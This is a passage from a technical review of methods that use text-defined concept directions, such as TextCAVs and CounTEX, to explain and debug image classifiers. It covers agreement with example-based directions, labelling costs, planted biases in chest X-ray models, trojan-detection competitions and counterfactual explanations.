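A text-defined direction has no such variation between concept sets, because the same sentence always gives the same vector. The probe images still introduce some variation, but all concepts share one map, so its errors affect all of them together. A repeatable direction can still be inaccurate. Changing the wording is the closest equivalent to changing the set of photos, and a user who tries only one wording will not see how much the direction depends on it.

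### Do text and examples point the same way?

There is some indirect evidence that text-defined and example-based directions capture similar concepts. Moayeri and colleagues took the weight vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from three models, mapped them into CLIP's space and had a language model turn each into a single word. A class's weight vector is a kind of example-based direction, trained on over a thousand labelled images. Human raters judged the word relevant to the class for 95% of the ResNet-50's vectors, 94% for a supervised transformer and 92% for a self-supervised one.

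In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) described directions in words without using a map. They took ten directions representing the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and collected the ImageNet images that best matched each one. They then used CLIP to choose fitting words from a list of 20,000. The words suited nine of the ten classes. The exception was "frog", for which the summary word was "mating" and "frog" came fifth.

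Both results show that a direction and its text are closer to each other than to most alternatives, but the two may still be far apart. A direction can have a cosine of 0.2 with the right text and still match it better than it matches 20,000 other words.

A direct test would be simple for any concept with plenty of labelled images. Split the images into two halves, compute an example-based direction from each, and let r be the cosine similarity between them. Then compute the average cosine q between the text-defined direction and the two halves. If the halves differ only through independent noise, the cosine between the text-defined direction and the noise-free example-based direction is

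q / √r

With r = 0.64 and q = 0.40, this gives 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. The raw figure of 0.40 would understate the agreement. Splitting one collection can't reveal errors that both halves share, so it would be better to take the two sets from different sources, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

The test should also compare directions of the same kind. Directions from a map into the joint space should be compared with a classifier's weights, and directions from a map out of it with a difference of means. Otherwise, a low cosine could come from the choice of formula rather than from the text.

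### Do they give the same class sensitivities?

Even when a text-defined direction agrees moderately with an example-based one, the two can give a class sensitivity opposite signs, because class weights are usually almost at right angles to any one concept. In Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, ordinary directions have an average cosine of 0.06 with the weights of a related class. Suppose an example-based direction has that cosine, and the text-defined direction has a cosine of 0.54 with it and otherwise differs at random across 512 features. The cosine between the text-defined direction and the class weights is then 0.06 × 0.54, or about 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so its sign would be wrong about one time in five. If the example-based direction had a cosine of 0.25 with the class weights, the sign would almost never be wrong. Text and examples should therefore agree on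 the sign more often for a class's strongest concepts than for its weak ones.

TCAV scores are a bad basis for this comparison at the penultimate layer, where a single direction always scores 0 or 1. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) therefore averages 20 runs per concept, with new image sets each time. An average of 0.8 means that 16 of the runs were positive. The average measures how stable the sign is when the images change, not how strong the effect is. A direction defined from a single sentence gives only one run, so its score can't be compared with such an average.

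A rank correlation between the two sets of sensitivities for each class would be more informative. A constant offset from the modality gap would not affect it, as long as the directions are not rescaled. As with the cosines, it would need a second set of example images to show how much agreement is possible. Different ways of processing the same images can agree well. *FastCAV* (2025), a faster way of computing example-based directions, and the standard classifier both ranked "red" as the most important of four colours for ladybirds and for fire engines.

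Even if text-defined and example-based directions gave the same sensitivities, both could be wrong. The shape drawings from the previous section are a better test because Janizek and colleagues knew how much each model relied on each feature, but the drawings are far simpler than photographs.

### What 10, 500 or 5,000 concepts cost

Labelling accounts for most of the cost of example-based directions. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of 125 online workers, those asked which of eight concepts were present in a photo took a median of 17.4 seconds, or about 2.2 seconds per concept. They noticed only 72% of the concepts that were there. With 32 concepts to check per photo, workers spent 1.4 seconds on each and noticed 57%. It therefore seems sensible to have several people judge each image.

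The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- For an everyday concept, three people each judge 100 search results at 2.2 seconds per image, which takes 11 minutes. About half of the results show the concept.
- For an X-ray finding, one clinician labels 50 images with the finding and 50 without it at 30 seconds per image, which takes 50 minutes. Someone has already found suitable images.
- For text, an engineer spends four hours fitting and testing the map, once.
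- To check a text-defined direction, people look at 40 images, half of them the highest-scoring and half random. This takes 4.4 minutes for an everyday concept, with three people, and 20 minutes for an X-ray finding.

The table gives the total hours of human work:

| Concepts | Example images | Text, all directions checked | Text, at most 250 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
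| 500 everyday | 92 | 41 | 22 |
| 5,000 everyday | 917 | 371 | 22 |
| 10 X-ray | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 500 X-ray | 417 | 171 | 87 |
| 5,000 X-ray | 4,167 | 1,671 | 87 |

For ten everyday concepts, collecting images is quicker than defining directions from text. If the user checks every direction, text becomes quicker at about 36 everyday concepts or 8 X-ray findings. Because of this checking, text can reduce the time by at most a factor of 2.5, the ratio of labelling time to checking time, however many concepts there are.

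The large savings come from checking fewer directions. With the example-based method, users need example images before they can rank any concepts. With text, they can rank all 5,000 first and then check only those that matter. Nicolson and colleagues, for example, read the 50 highest-ranked sentences for each of five classes, 250 in all. They judged whether each sentence was relevant to its class, which is quicker than looking at X-rays but doesn't test the directions. At $12 an hour, the rate in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, labelling 5,000 everyday concepts would cost about $11,000. At an assumed $100 an hour for clinicians, labelling 5,000 X-ray findings would cost about $417,000, compared with $8,300 for checking 250.

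Checking only the top of the ranking can reveal a direction that scores too high, but it will miss an important concept whose direction is so poor that it ranks low. Also checking a random sample from the rest of the list would give some idea of how often this happens.

The computation is small by comparison. Fitting the map on a fifth of ImageNet means running about 256,000 images through two models, which should take less than an hour on one modern graphics processor. Encoding the text adds only seconds. An example-based direction also takes little compute, but 500 repetitions for each of 5,000 concepts would mean training 2.5 million classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means when the direction itself has to be stable, and cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over training a classifier.

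The estimates leave out the cost of training the joint model, which is reasonable only if a suitable one already exists. Radford and colleagues trained their largest vision transformer for 12 days on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours, not counting the work of collecting the training data. Nicolson and colleagues could use BiomedCLIP for X-rays, but in a field without such a model, training one would cost more than labelling images for a few hundred concepts.

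The estimate for X-rays may also overstate the effort needed to collect example images. Every X-ray in Nicolson and colleagues' dataset has a written report, and a program extracted the labels used to train their target model from those reports. The same approach could collect images for many other findings without a clinician. The labels would contain errors, but the concepts would come from the target model's own domain. Text has a clearer advantage where images have no reports or captions.

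### Generated images, retrieved images and a few labels

One way to combine the two approaches is to generate the example images from text. Astolfi and colleagues tested this for 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. They made 200 images per concept with each of three generators, collected 3,860 real images, and computed directions from differences of means in four networks. The cosine between directions from generated and real images averaged 0.54 for two of the generators and 0.59 for the third, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The cosine varied more by concept than by generator, with values of 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" and only 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron".

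These values are far above the 0.08 between ADE20k and Pascal, but the two studies are hard to compare. Ramaswamy and colleagues used classifier weights, with separate negative images for each direction. Astolfi and colleagues subtracted the same negative images from both versions, which gives the two directions a shared component regardless of the concept. The cosine between mismatched concepts, such as generated "striped" and real "metal", would show how much of the 0.54 is due to that component.

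The generated directions also gave different explanations. Astolfi and colleagues measured how much each concept contributes to a class, using a score that also depends on how strongly the concept appears in the class's images. For "spotted" and the class "dalmatian", the score was 0.17 with real examples and 0.02 to 0.03 with generated ones. They then used an image editor to remove the concept from photos of the class. The scores fell by 0.031 on average with real examples, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. With real examples, the score tended to fall more where the class probability also fell more (a rank correlation of 0.66), so the directions from real examples do seem to track something the models use.

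Directions from two sets of generated images agreed more closely than directions from two sets of real images, at every set size. A user who judged quality by repeatability would therefore prefer the generated directions, but they probably agree more because the generated images are less varied. Each concept took 5 to 10 minutes of computing on a desktop graphics card, so 5,000 concepts would take 400 to 800 hours. This costs less than labelling but takes much longer than encoding a sentence.

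Retrieval avoids artificial images. The user has a model score a large collection of unlabelled images for the concept, takes the top images as examples, and computes a direction from them in the usual way. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* did this with automatically assigned labels. For each of seven concepts, it took the top tenth of the training images and drew sets of 100 from them. It also ran a version with only benign moles in the pool, which is a useful precaution because a set made up largely of melanomas would give a direction that partly represents melanoma. For comparison, the study used sets of 60 images in which experts had marked the concept.

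If CLIP scores the images, retrieval is close to LG-CAV with yes-or-no labels instead of scores, and it inherits CLIP's mistakes in the same way. Its main advantage is that the user can look through the images and remove the wrong ones before computing the direction. It fails for concepts that hardly appear in the collection. Huang and colleagues found that the highest- and lowest-scoring probe images give better directions than random ones, which suggests that such images are a good basis for retrieval, but they didn't test retrieval with ordinary directions.

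The best-tested hybrid method combines text with a few labelled images. On Broden, the full LG-CAV with 20 labelled images did better than the linear map or the same 20 images alone for all three target models in the table. Under the assumptions above, labelling 20 images takes about 2 minutes for an everyday concept and 10 minutes for an X-ray finding. The images that people look at to check a text-defined direction could serve as the labelled examples, so the improvement may take almost no extra labelling time. The user would then need other images to test the improved direction.

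## Finding what a class depends on, including planted faults

A ranking of concepts for a class can reveal faults in a classifier. If "firefighter" ranks near the top for "fire truck", the model may be recognising the people rather than the vehicle. To test whether rankings reveal such faults, researchers plant a known fault in a model and check whether it appears in the ranking.

### The ranking procedure

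Nicolson and colleagues' method, TextCAVs, ranks concepts for a class in four steps:

1. Encode each candidate text with CLIP to get its text vector t.
2. Map t into the target model's space to get a direction, h(t).
3. Take the dot product of h(t) with the gradient of the class score, which gives the class sensitivity.
4. Sort the texts by class sensitivity.

A person then reads the top of the list and looks for concepts that don't belong there.

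The class score is linear in the penultimate-layer activations, so its gradient is wₖ for every image. Finding what a class depends on therefore requires no images once the map exists. Nicolson and colleagues obtain the gradient by feeding the model an array of zeros, and any other input would give the same result.

At earlier layers, the gradient depends on the image. Suppose the layers in between pass on a feature z₁ only when it exceeds 1, so that the class score is 2 · max(0, z₁ − 1). The gradient is then 2 for images with z₁ above 1 and 0 for those below. An array of zeros could give a gradient of 0 and hide the class's dependence on the feature. The user would have to compute the sensitivity for many real images of the class and average the results, or count the positive ones as Kim and colleagues do. Nicolson and colleagues used only the penultimate layer.

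The linear case also allows a shortcut. Leaving out the constant d, which doesn't affect the ranking,

wₖ · Ht = (Hᵀwₖ) · t

The vector Hᵀwₖ lies in CLIP's space and doesn't depend on the concept, so the user can compute it once per class. Testing another word then takes one text encoding and one dot product, which is fast enough to try out ideas as they come up. The formula also means that the top-ranked texts are those with the largest dot products with this vector.

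### Why a plausible list is weak evidence

For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the top concepts for "bucket" included "crab buckets", "diaper pail", "laundry basket" and "watering can". For "cellphone", they included "mp3 player", "phone case", "memory card" and "walkman". Nicolson and colleagues note that all the concepts relate to their class, and take this as a sign that the method's explanations are reliable.

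But nearly all of these concepts name the object itself or similar objects. Any model that recognises buckets should have a vector Hᵀwₖ that points roughly towards CLIP's vector for "bucket". Words close to "bucket" in CLIP's space will then rank high, whichever visual cues the model uses. Sorting the same concepts by their similarity to the word "bucket", without any target model, might produce much the same list.

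Nicolson and colleagues don't report comparing the model's concept ranking with one based on the class name alone, but doing so takes only seconds. The interesting concepts are those that rank much higher for the model. "Musk turtle" and "snapping turtle", which rank high for "bullfrog", could be examples. They may rank high because the model responds to ponds, or only because CLIP places frogs and turtles close together.

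### A planted bias in chest X-rays

The chest X-ray experiment is a better test because Nicolson and colleagues knew what one of the models had probably learned. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect a "no finding" class and four conditions, including atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung. For a second model, they removed from the training set every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. All the remaining atelectasis patients had a device, so the model could learn to look for devices instead of collapsed lungs.

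They then ranked the 5,000 sentences from radiology reports for each class, using BiomedCLIP, and read the top 50. For atelectasis, 13 of the 50 sentences mentioned support devices with the standard model and 44 with the biased one. The biased model's top five were all about devices, for example "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately". Nicolson and colleagues also recorded what share of the 50 sentences named or implied the condition itself:

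| Class | AUROC, standard model | AUROC, biased model | Relevant share, standard model | Relevant share, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For atelectasis, the number of relevant sentences fell from 28 to 2. It changed by at most 5 in the other classes, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

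The AUROC for atelectasis fell by only 0.05, and someone with only the biased model would not know it had fallen. On test images with the same bias as the training set, the biased model reached 0.81, which looks better than the standard model's 0.73. A hospital that tested the model on its own equally biased data would see no problem. The ranking revealed the bias without any X-rays of atelectasis patients who had no device.

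This was a favourable case, though, because the planted correlation was perfect and devices are easy to see (a separate model detected them with an AUROC of 0.92). We can't tell from this experiment whether the ranking would reveal a bias in which, say, 70% of the patients had a device. Nicolson and colleagues also labelled the sentences themselves, and they don't mention using a second reader or hiding which model each sentence came from. That matters little for deciding whether a sentence mentions a tube, but more for deciding whether it implies a disease.

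The 13 device sentences for the standard model are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of all 5,000 sentences that mention devices. If a quarter do, 13 out of 50 is about what we'd expect by chance. If only 5% do, the standard model may depend on devices too. Anyone auditing a single model should count this share first.

Another check is to repair the model and see whether the explanation changes. Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) did this in *Caption-Driven Explainability* with a network that distinguished handwritten fives from eights. In the training images, all fives were red and all eights green. They replaced parts of CLIP's image encoder with similar parts of the digit network, rather than fitting a map, then looked at which captions the images matched. Colour dominated the matches at first, but shape did after they retrained the network on greyscale images.

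However, they used only four captions, which described colour or shape, so the method could not have pointed to anything unexpected. It also transferred at most 3,840 of the network's 22,720 activation maps to CLIP, and the result may depend on which maps it transferred.

### Hidden triggers and human judges

In both experiments, the same researchers planted the fault and tested the method. In a competition at the 2024 Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), different people planted the faults and looked for them. The planted faults were trojans, which make a network predict a chosen class whenever a certain trigger appears. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) had proposed trojans as a benchmark because looking for an unknown trigger resembles looking for a real bug, but the organisers know the answer.

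The network, trained on ImageNet, had 12 publicly known trojans of three types:

- Patches, such as a smiley pasted into the photo, which made the network predict "bullfrog".
- Styles, such as restyling the whole photo to look like elephant skin, which led to "ice cream".
- Natural features, such as a fork somewhere in the scene, which led to "cicada".

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants submitted images or captions for each trojan. A hundred people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. TextCAVs came third of the four ranked entries, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The winning entry, which set a new record, trained an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network.

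TextCAVs did better in the second challenge, which was to find four secret triggers by any means. It identified spoons as the trigger for "lawn mower", carrots for "drum", chairs for "coho salmon" and potted plants for "punching bag". The only other entry to find all four was the winner of the first challenge. Two other entries found three, and one found a single trigger. Each contestant had one guess per trojan, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

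These triggers were also weaker, causing the intended error 18% to 40% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the patches and styles. The method can therefore find a dependence that affects a minority of images.

Some features of the challenge made the search easier. Casper and colleagues' list of trojans marks only the trigger names as revealed afterwards, which implies that contestants knew the target classes. They had to search only four classes instead of 1,000, and they knew that each had a fault. The triggers were everyday objects with common names. Users could also inspect the rankings and test more words, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the method.

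Casper and colleagues report that several methods had by then helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but that the style triggers were still hard to find. They suggest that current tools may not be able to interpret styles, or that these particular styles were too hard for people to recognise. Vocabulary is unlikely to be the problem for text-based methods, since "jellybeans" and "wood grain" are ordinary words. But CLIP probably associates "jellybeans" with pictures of sweets, and may embed a piggy bank repainted in their colours quite differently.

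### Subtracting a clean model's sensitivities

The captions for the first challenge came from an automated version of TextCAVs. Ordinary rankings would have been of little use to the judges, because names for the class itself take up the top places. Nicolson therefore computed the class sensitivities for a second, clean ImageNet model and ranked concepts by the difference:

difference = sensitivity in the trojaned model − sensitivity in the clean model

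"Frog" should matter to the "bullfrog" class in both models, so it should mostly cancel out. "Smiley" should move up the list because it should matter only to the trojaned model. The judges saw the top five concepts for each class.

Subtraction works only if the two sets of sensitivities are on a similar scale. Suppose the clean model's sensitivities are 1.0 for "frog" and 0 for "smiley", and the trojaned model's are 2.0 and 0.6, partly because its features are twice as large. The differences are 1.0 and 0.6, so "frog" still ranks first. If the trojaned model's values are halved to match the scales, the differences become 0 and 0.3, and "smiley" ranks first. A user could match the scales by dividing each model's sensitivities for a class by their standard deviation over the concept list. Constant offsets again don't affect the ranking.

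The trigger, or something close to it, must also be on the list. A list based on ImageNet's classes, like Nicolson's, covers many everyday objects but could easily omit an unusual logo.

The method also assumes that the clean model doesn't have the fault. That is a safe assumption for a trojan, but two models trained on the same photos may have learned the same misleading association, and subtraction would then remove the evidence of it. Comparing a model with its earlier version can likewise reveal what changed during fine-tuning, but not faults that were already there.

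### Using text in place of test images

Language can also help find faults without ranking directions. For example, Zhang and colleagues use descriptions instead of images to test classifiers built on CLIP's vectors.

They trained one classifier on photos in which 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Another learned shapes from orange triangles and green squares only. Zhang and colleagues then compared the accuracy predicted from text with the accuracy on real images:

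| Group | Predicted from text (%) | On images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3 | 65.2 |
| Green triangles | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Orange squares | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| Pink triangles | 50.4 | 98.6 |

The text revealed both planted faults. Adding "ocean" to a description raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, while "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles as a correct discovery, because the classifier never saw any in training. But the classifier recognised almost all of them, so this discovery was a false alarm.

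Continuing the bird classifier's training on text descriptions of the groups it got wrong raised its accuracy from 32% to 56% on waterbirds on land, and from 65% to 83% on landbirds on water. A method that used images with labelled backgrounds reached 74% on waterbirds on land.

In *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to classifiers that weren't built on CLIP. They trained a function from CLIP's space to the target model's and passed the mapped text vectors to the target's final layer. A language model suggested the attributes to test, so the search required no labelled images. For a hair-colour classifier, the method identified men with blond hair as a weak spot, although its list also included "blue" and "grin".

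Jiang and colleagues checked whether the attributes they found could retrieve images from the groups the classifier got wrong. On average, 95% of the top ten images were correct for birds, 100% for faces and 56% for a more varied dataset. However, this measure uses only the best match among 36 candidate attributes per class and ignores false alarms, so a user would still have to sort through the other candidates.

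Jiang and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about linear maps out of the joint space. For each group, they compared the classifier's accuracy on mapped text with its accuracy on images. Depending on the dataset, the average difference was between 4 and 18 percentage points with the best small non-linear network, and between 29 and 65 points with a linear map.

This is a harder test than ranking concepts, because each text vector must fall on the correct side of a class boundary, while ranking only requires the right order. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their maps on each task's own training images, which are much less varied than ImageNet. But nobody seems to have tested whether a non-linear map would give better rankings too.

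*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) maps the target model's features into CLIP's space to find which part of the model causes an error. If CLIP's text vectors classify the mapped features correctly, the backbone has kept the necessary information, so the final layer probably caused the error. Otherwise, the backbone is the more likely cause. Of 145 images that a ResNet-18 got wrong and CLIP got right, this method attributed 61 errors to the backbone and 84 to the final layer.

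Hu and colleagues tested the method by randomising some of the model's weights. When they damaged units throughout the backbone, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the backbone, and when they damaged the final layer, it attributed 98% to that layer. But when they damaged only one block of the backbone, it attributed just 28% of the errors to the backbone. The backbone can therefore be faulty even when the mapped features are classified correctly.

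Hu and colleagues also compared how strongly the mapped features matched pairs of concepts, such as "wheels" and "tail". In photos of misclassified trucks with backbone errors, "wheels" and "text" scored higher than irrelevant concepts less often than in photos of correctly classified trucks. They conclude that the model handles these two concepts badly. But only eight misclassified trucks had backbone errors, so one photo changes a rate for that group by 12.5 percentage points. The reported differences of 25 to 45 points could come from two to four photos.

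### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults tend to be strong and easy to describe, but faults learned from ordinary data may not be. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) studied a known shortcut in a public set of chest X-rays. Many patients with a pneumothorax (air around the lung) already had a chest tube to treat it. A model can therefore learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

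Ghosh and colleagues mapped the classifier's features into the joint space of a chest X-ray version of CLIP. Using images of pneumothorax patients, they subtracted the mean mapped features of the misclassified images from those of the correctly classified ones. They then retrieved the 100 report sentences that best matched the difference. Many of these sentences mentioned tubes. They used a language model to suggest possible causes of the errors from the sentences. To test each suggestion, they divided the images by how well the mapped features matched it and compared error rates between the groups.

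The classifier found the pneumothorax in about 98% of the images that matched "chest tube" and 31% of the others. The classifier does rely on chest tubes, but the mapped features are a poor way to measure how much. The gap probably exaggerates the dependence because the images were grouped using the same features the classifier uses. An image whose features don't resemble a typical pneumothorax is more likely to be misclassified and also more likely to end up in the group without tubes, whether or not the patient has one. For patients labeled in the dataset as having no tube, Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.3% with standard training.

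Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looked for faults without using the classifier's errors. They trained a linear layer on CLIP's vectors to recognise ImageNet's classes. Its weights lie in CLIP's space, so they can be compared with text directly, like the vector Hᵀwₖ in TextCAVs. Each concept's score for class k is

wₖ · t − (lowest value of w · t for any class)

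Before ranking, Păduraru and colleagues used a language model and a dictionary to remove every concept related to any of the classes. This deals with the problem of plausible lists, since "crab buckets" can no longer rank near the top. However, it also hides faults that involve other ImageNet classes, such as recognising one object by another that often appears next to it.

One of the remaining concepts was "firemen", for the class "fire truck". The test used 1,000 generated images of peafowl alone and 1,000 of peafowl with firefighters, checked by hand to confirm that they matched their descriptions. Accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3% when firefighters were present, and the classifier labelled 93.4% of those images as fire trucks, although none contained a fire truck. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of Bernese mountain dogs reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, and the classifier labelled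 37.2% of the altered pictures as American lobsters.

Other ImageNet models, trained without text, also did worse on these images. With firefighters present, a ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl and a more recent transformer recognised 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the association comes mainly from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with fire trucks. If so, subtracting a clean ImageNet model's sensitivities could have hidden this fault.

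For the other models, Păduraru and colleagues' main results give only the fall in accuracy. Some of that fall may be because the bird is smaller or partly hidden when people are in the picture. Images of peafowl with, say, chefs would separate the two explanations. They also tested only three concepts with generated images, so we don't know how many of the other concepts on their lists would be confirmed by the same test.

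CLIP's own faults can turn up in such searches. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including confusion between the two meanings of "crane" and errors caused by writing in the image. Classifiers defined by text relied less on misleading visual associations than linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors, but they had more trouble with ambiguous words and with writing in images. A suspicious concept in a text-based ranking therefore needs to be tested on images with the target model.

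*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) does this with real photos. It collects pictures that contain a misleading feature but not the class itself, such as a feeder with bees on it, and checks whether ImageNet models still predict the class that usually appears with that feature. The resulting collection, Spurious ImageNet, contains confirmed faults that nobody planted, so it could also serve as a benchmark for TextCAVs. The test would rank a broad list of concepts for each affected class, then record where the known feature falls and how many of the concepts above it fail the same photo test. No such test of TextCAVs seems to have been published.

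## Scoring images, explaining single predictions and removing concepts

A class ranking at the penultimate layer is the same for every image of the class. Users can also apply text vectors to a single image, to score it or change its features. This lets them search a photo collection, investigate why the model got one photo wrong, or test whether a prediction changes when a concept is removed. Scores only show which concepts tend to accompany a prediction. Showing that the prediction depends on a concept requires changing the concept and checking whether the prediction changes.

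### Classifiers built on concept scores

Moayeri and colleagues built a RIVAL10 classifier on 28 attribute scores, which are the similarities between the attribute texts and a ResNet-50's mapped features. The classifier is a linear layer trained on these scores, and it was 93.8% accurate, against 94.5% with the true labels. Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, so a user can read off exactly how much each concept contributed. If "wheels" has a similarity of 0.25 and a weight of 8 for "truck", it adds 2 to the truck score.

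This breakdown is exact for the new classifier but doesn't explain the original one. The new layer replaces the ResNet-50's final layer, and its weights show how 28 scores can separate ten classes. The original model could recognise trucks by the road beneath them while the new classifier relies on "wheels". Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two classifiers that are each right on 94% of images can disagree on up to 12% of them.

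To get closer to an explanation, a user could train the layer to reproduce the target model's class scores instead of the correct labels, then measure R² on held-out images. Even a high R² would only be correlational evidence, because the layer could use "wheels" where the target model uses "road" if the two usually appear together.

### Shifts, searches and decoded class vectors

Concept scores can also describe how two image collections differ. ObjectNet is a test set of photos taken in people's homes, and models trained on ImageNet do badly on it. Moayeri and colleagues used a ResNet-50's mapped features to score ImageNet and ObjectNet images for "indoors". The ObjectNet scores were significantly higher by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. The researchers suggest tracking a list of concepts after deployment and automatically flagging those that shift.

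With thousands of images, even a tiny shift is statistically significant, so the size of the shift is more useful than the test result. Testing many concepts also produces false alarms. At a 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 unchanged concepts would appear to have shifted. Even a real shift may not be the cause of lower accuracy, because photos taken in homes probably also differ in clutter, lighting and viewpoint. Comparing error rates for indoor and outdoor photos of the same objects would be a better test.

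Moayeri and colleagues found that searching for images with a single sentence, such as "a dog on the beach at sunset", works poorly because CLIP weights the words unevenly and often fails to account for negation. They instead score each concept separately and keep images that meet every threshold, such as a score at least three standard deviations above the mean. For "not snow", the score must fall below a threshold. With this method they found images of skis without snow or people, and of orange cats outdoors.

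Three standard deviations is a strict threshold. If the scores were normally distributed, about 1,700 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would pass for one concept, and probably none would pass for three unrelated concepts. Users therefore need looser thresholds unless the concepts often appear together. A successful search shows that the target model's features contain the concepts, but not whether the class scores use them. Users can test that with the images the search finds. For example, if a model recognises skis much less often in photos without snow, it may depend on the snow.

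Moayeri and colleagues decoded class weight vectors into words without a concept list. They used each mapped vector to steer GPT-2, a language model, as it completed "Image of a" with one word. Raters who saw a collage of images from the class judged 92% to 95% of these words relevant, though they would presumably have accepted "dog" for any breed. As with plausible rankings, we'd expect relevant words whichever visual cues the image classifier uses, so the ratings don't show which cues those are.

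The map is also meant to take an image's features as input, but a weight vector contains detector weights. In the earlier example with two features, mapping the class weights (1, −0.8) directly gives (0.5, −0.8), leaving out the constant, so the second entry looks more important. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix before mapping them gives (2, −0.8), which describes how CLIP's vector changes with the class score. Here the first entry looks more important. Decoding both vectors would show whether the resulting word depends on this choice.

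### CounTEX: the smallest change that alters a prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, introduced CounTEX, which looks for such a change along directions defined by text. For each image, it works as follows:

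1. Map the target model's features z into CLIP's space to get g(z).
2. Add an amount aᵢ of each concept direction vᵢ. Each direction is the concept's text vector minus that of a neutral prompt, scaled to length 1.
3. Map the result back with h and pass it to the target model's final layer.
4. Adjust the amounts until the prediction changes to the chosen class.

The loss combines cross-entropy for the new class with penalties on the amounts aᵢ and on the distance from the original vector. A large positive aᵢ means the image needs more of the concept to get the new label, and a negative one means it needs less. Kim, Oh and colleagues trained both maps, which are small non-linear networks, on ImageNet without labels.

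In a linear version, the amounts follow from class sensitivities. Suppose the original class leads the new class k by D points, and call the original class o. Adding one unit of concept i reduces the lead by

dᵢ = (wₖ − wₒ) · Hvᵢ

which is the difference between the two class sensitivities. The amounts with the smallest sum of squares that close the gap are

aᵢ = D · dᵢ / (sum of dⱼ² over all concepts)

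For example, the lead might be 3 points, with each added unit of "water" reducing it by 2 and each removed unit of "field" reducing it by 1. The solution is then to add 1.2 units of water and remove 0.6 units of field. An image with a lead of 6 points would need twice as much of both, so the concepts would rank the same for every image with this pair of classes.

CounTEX's rankings can differ between images. Because its target models also end in a linear layer, these differences must come from the non-linear maps rather than the model under study, apart from the influence of other high-scoring classes. A user who wants explanations truly specific to an image would have to intervene at an earlier layer.

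Another problem is that a round trip through CLIP's space changes the features even when no concept is added. On held-out images, the relative error was 0.22 to 0.25 for the map into CLIP's space and 0.23 to 0.33 for the map out of it, compared with 0.68 to 0.77 for two images of the same class and 0 for a perfect map. The round trip alone could therefore change a prediction near the decision boundary. To avoid this, the user can add only the difference the concepts make, h(g(z) + Δ) − h(g(z)), to the original features, where Δ is the sum of the concept changes.

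Kim, Oh and colleagues tested CounTEX on animals and birds whose classes come with lists of attributes. For a change from zebra to polar bear, a good explanation should rank the polar bear's distinguishing attributes high and the zebra's low. They compared it with CCE, an earlier counterfactual method that uses directions from example images. The model accuracies are from the paper's appendix (2023):

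| Target model | Dataset | Model accuracy (%) | AUROC, CCE | AUROC, CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Animals | 81.1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | Animals | 91.2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | Birds | 62.9 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 74.0 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX did better every time, but the test measures agreement with facts about animals, not with what the model relies on. If a model recognised polar bears only by the snow, a correct explanation would score badly. The text vectors of the class names alone might also score well, as with class rankings, but the paper reports no such baseline.

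CCE's concept classifiers, trained on up to 50 web images per concept, were 97% to 98% accurate for the ResNets on animal attributes but only 70% to 73% accurate on bird attributes. Yet CCE's explanations were worse for animals than for birds, so detecting a concept accurately evidently doesn't guarantee a good counterfactual. This fits the earlier distinction between detector weights and feature changes.

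The most direct evidence comes from one photo of a hippopotamus that a classifier built on CLIP labelled "rhinoceros". According to CounTEX, the image needed more "water" and less "field". Kim, Oh and colleagues used an image editor to replace the background with water, and the prediction changed to "hippopotamus". In the training photos, rhinos usually stood in fields and hippos were often in water. The edit changed the image itself, so the test doesn't rely on CLIP to judge the result. But it is a single example, without a control such as a sandy background, and this classifier needed no map, so the result can't show whether the maps work.

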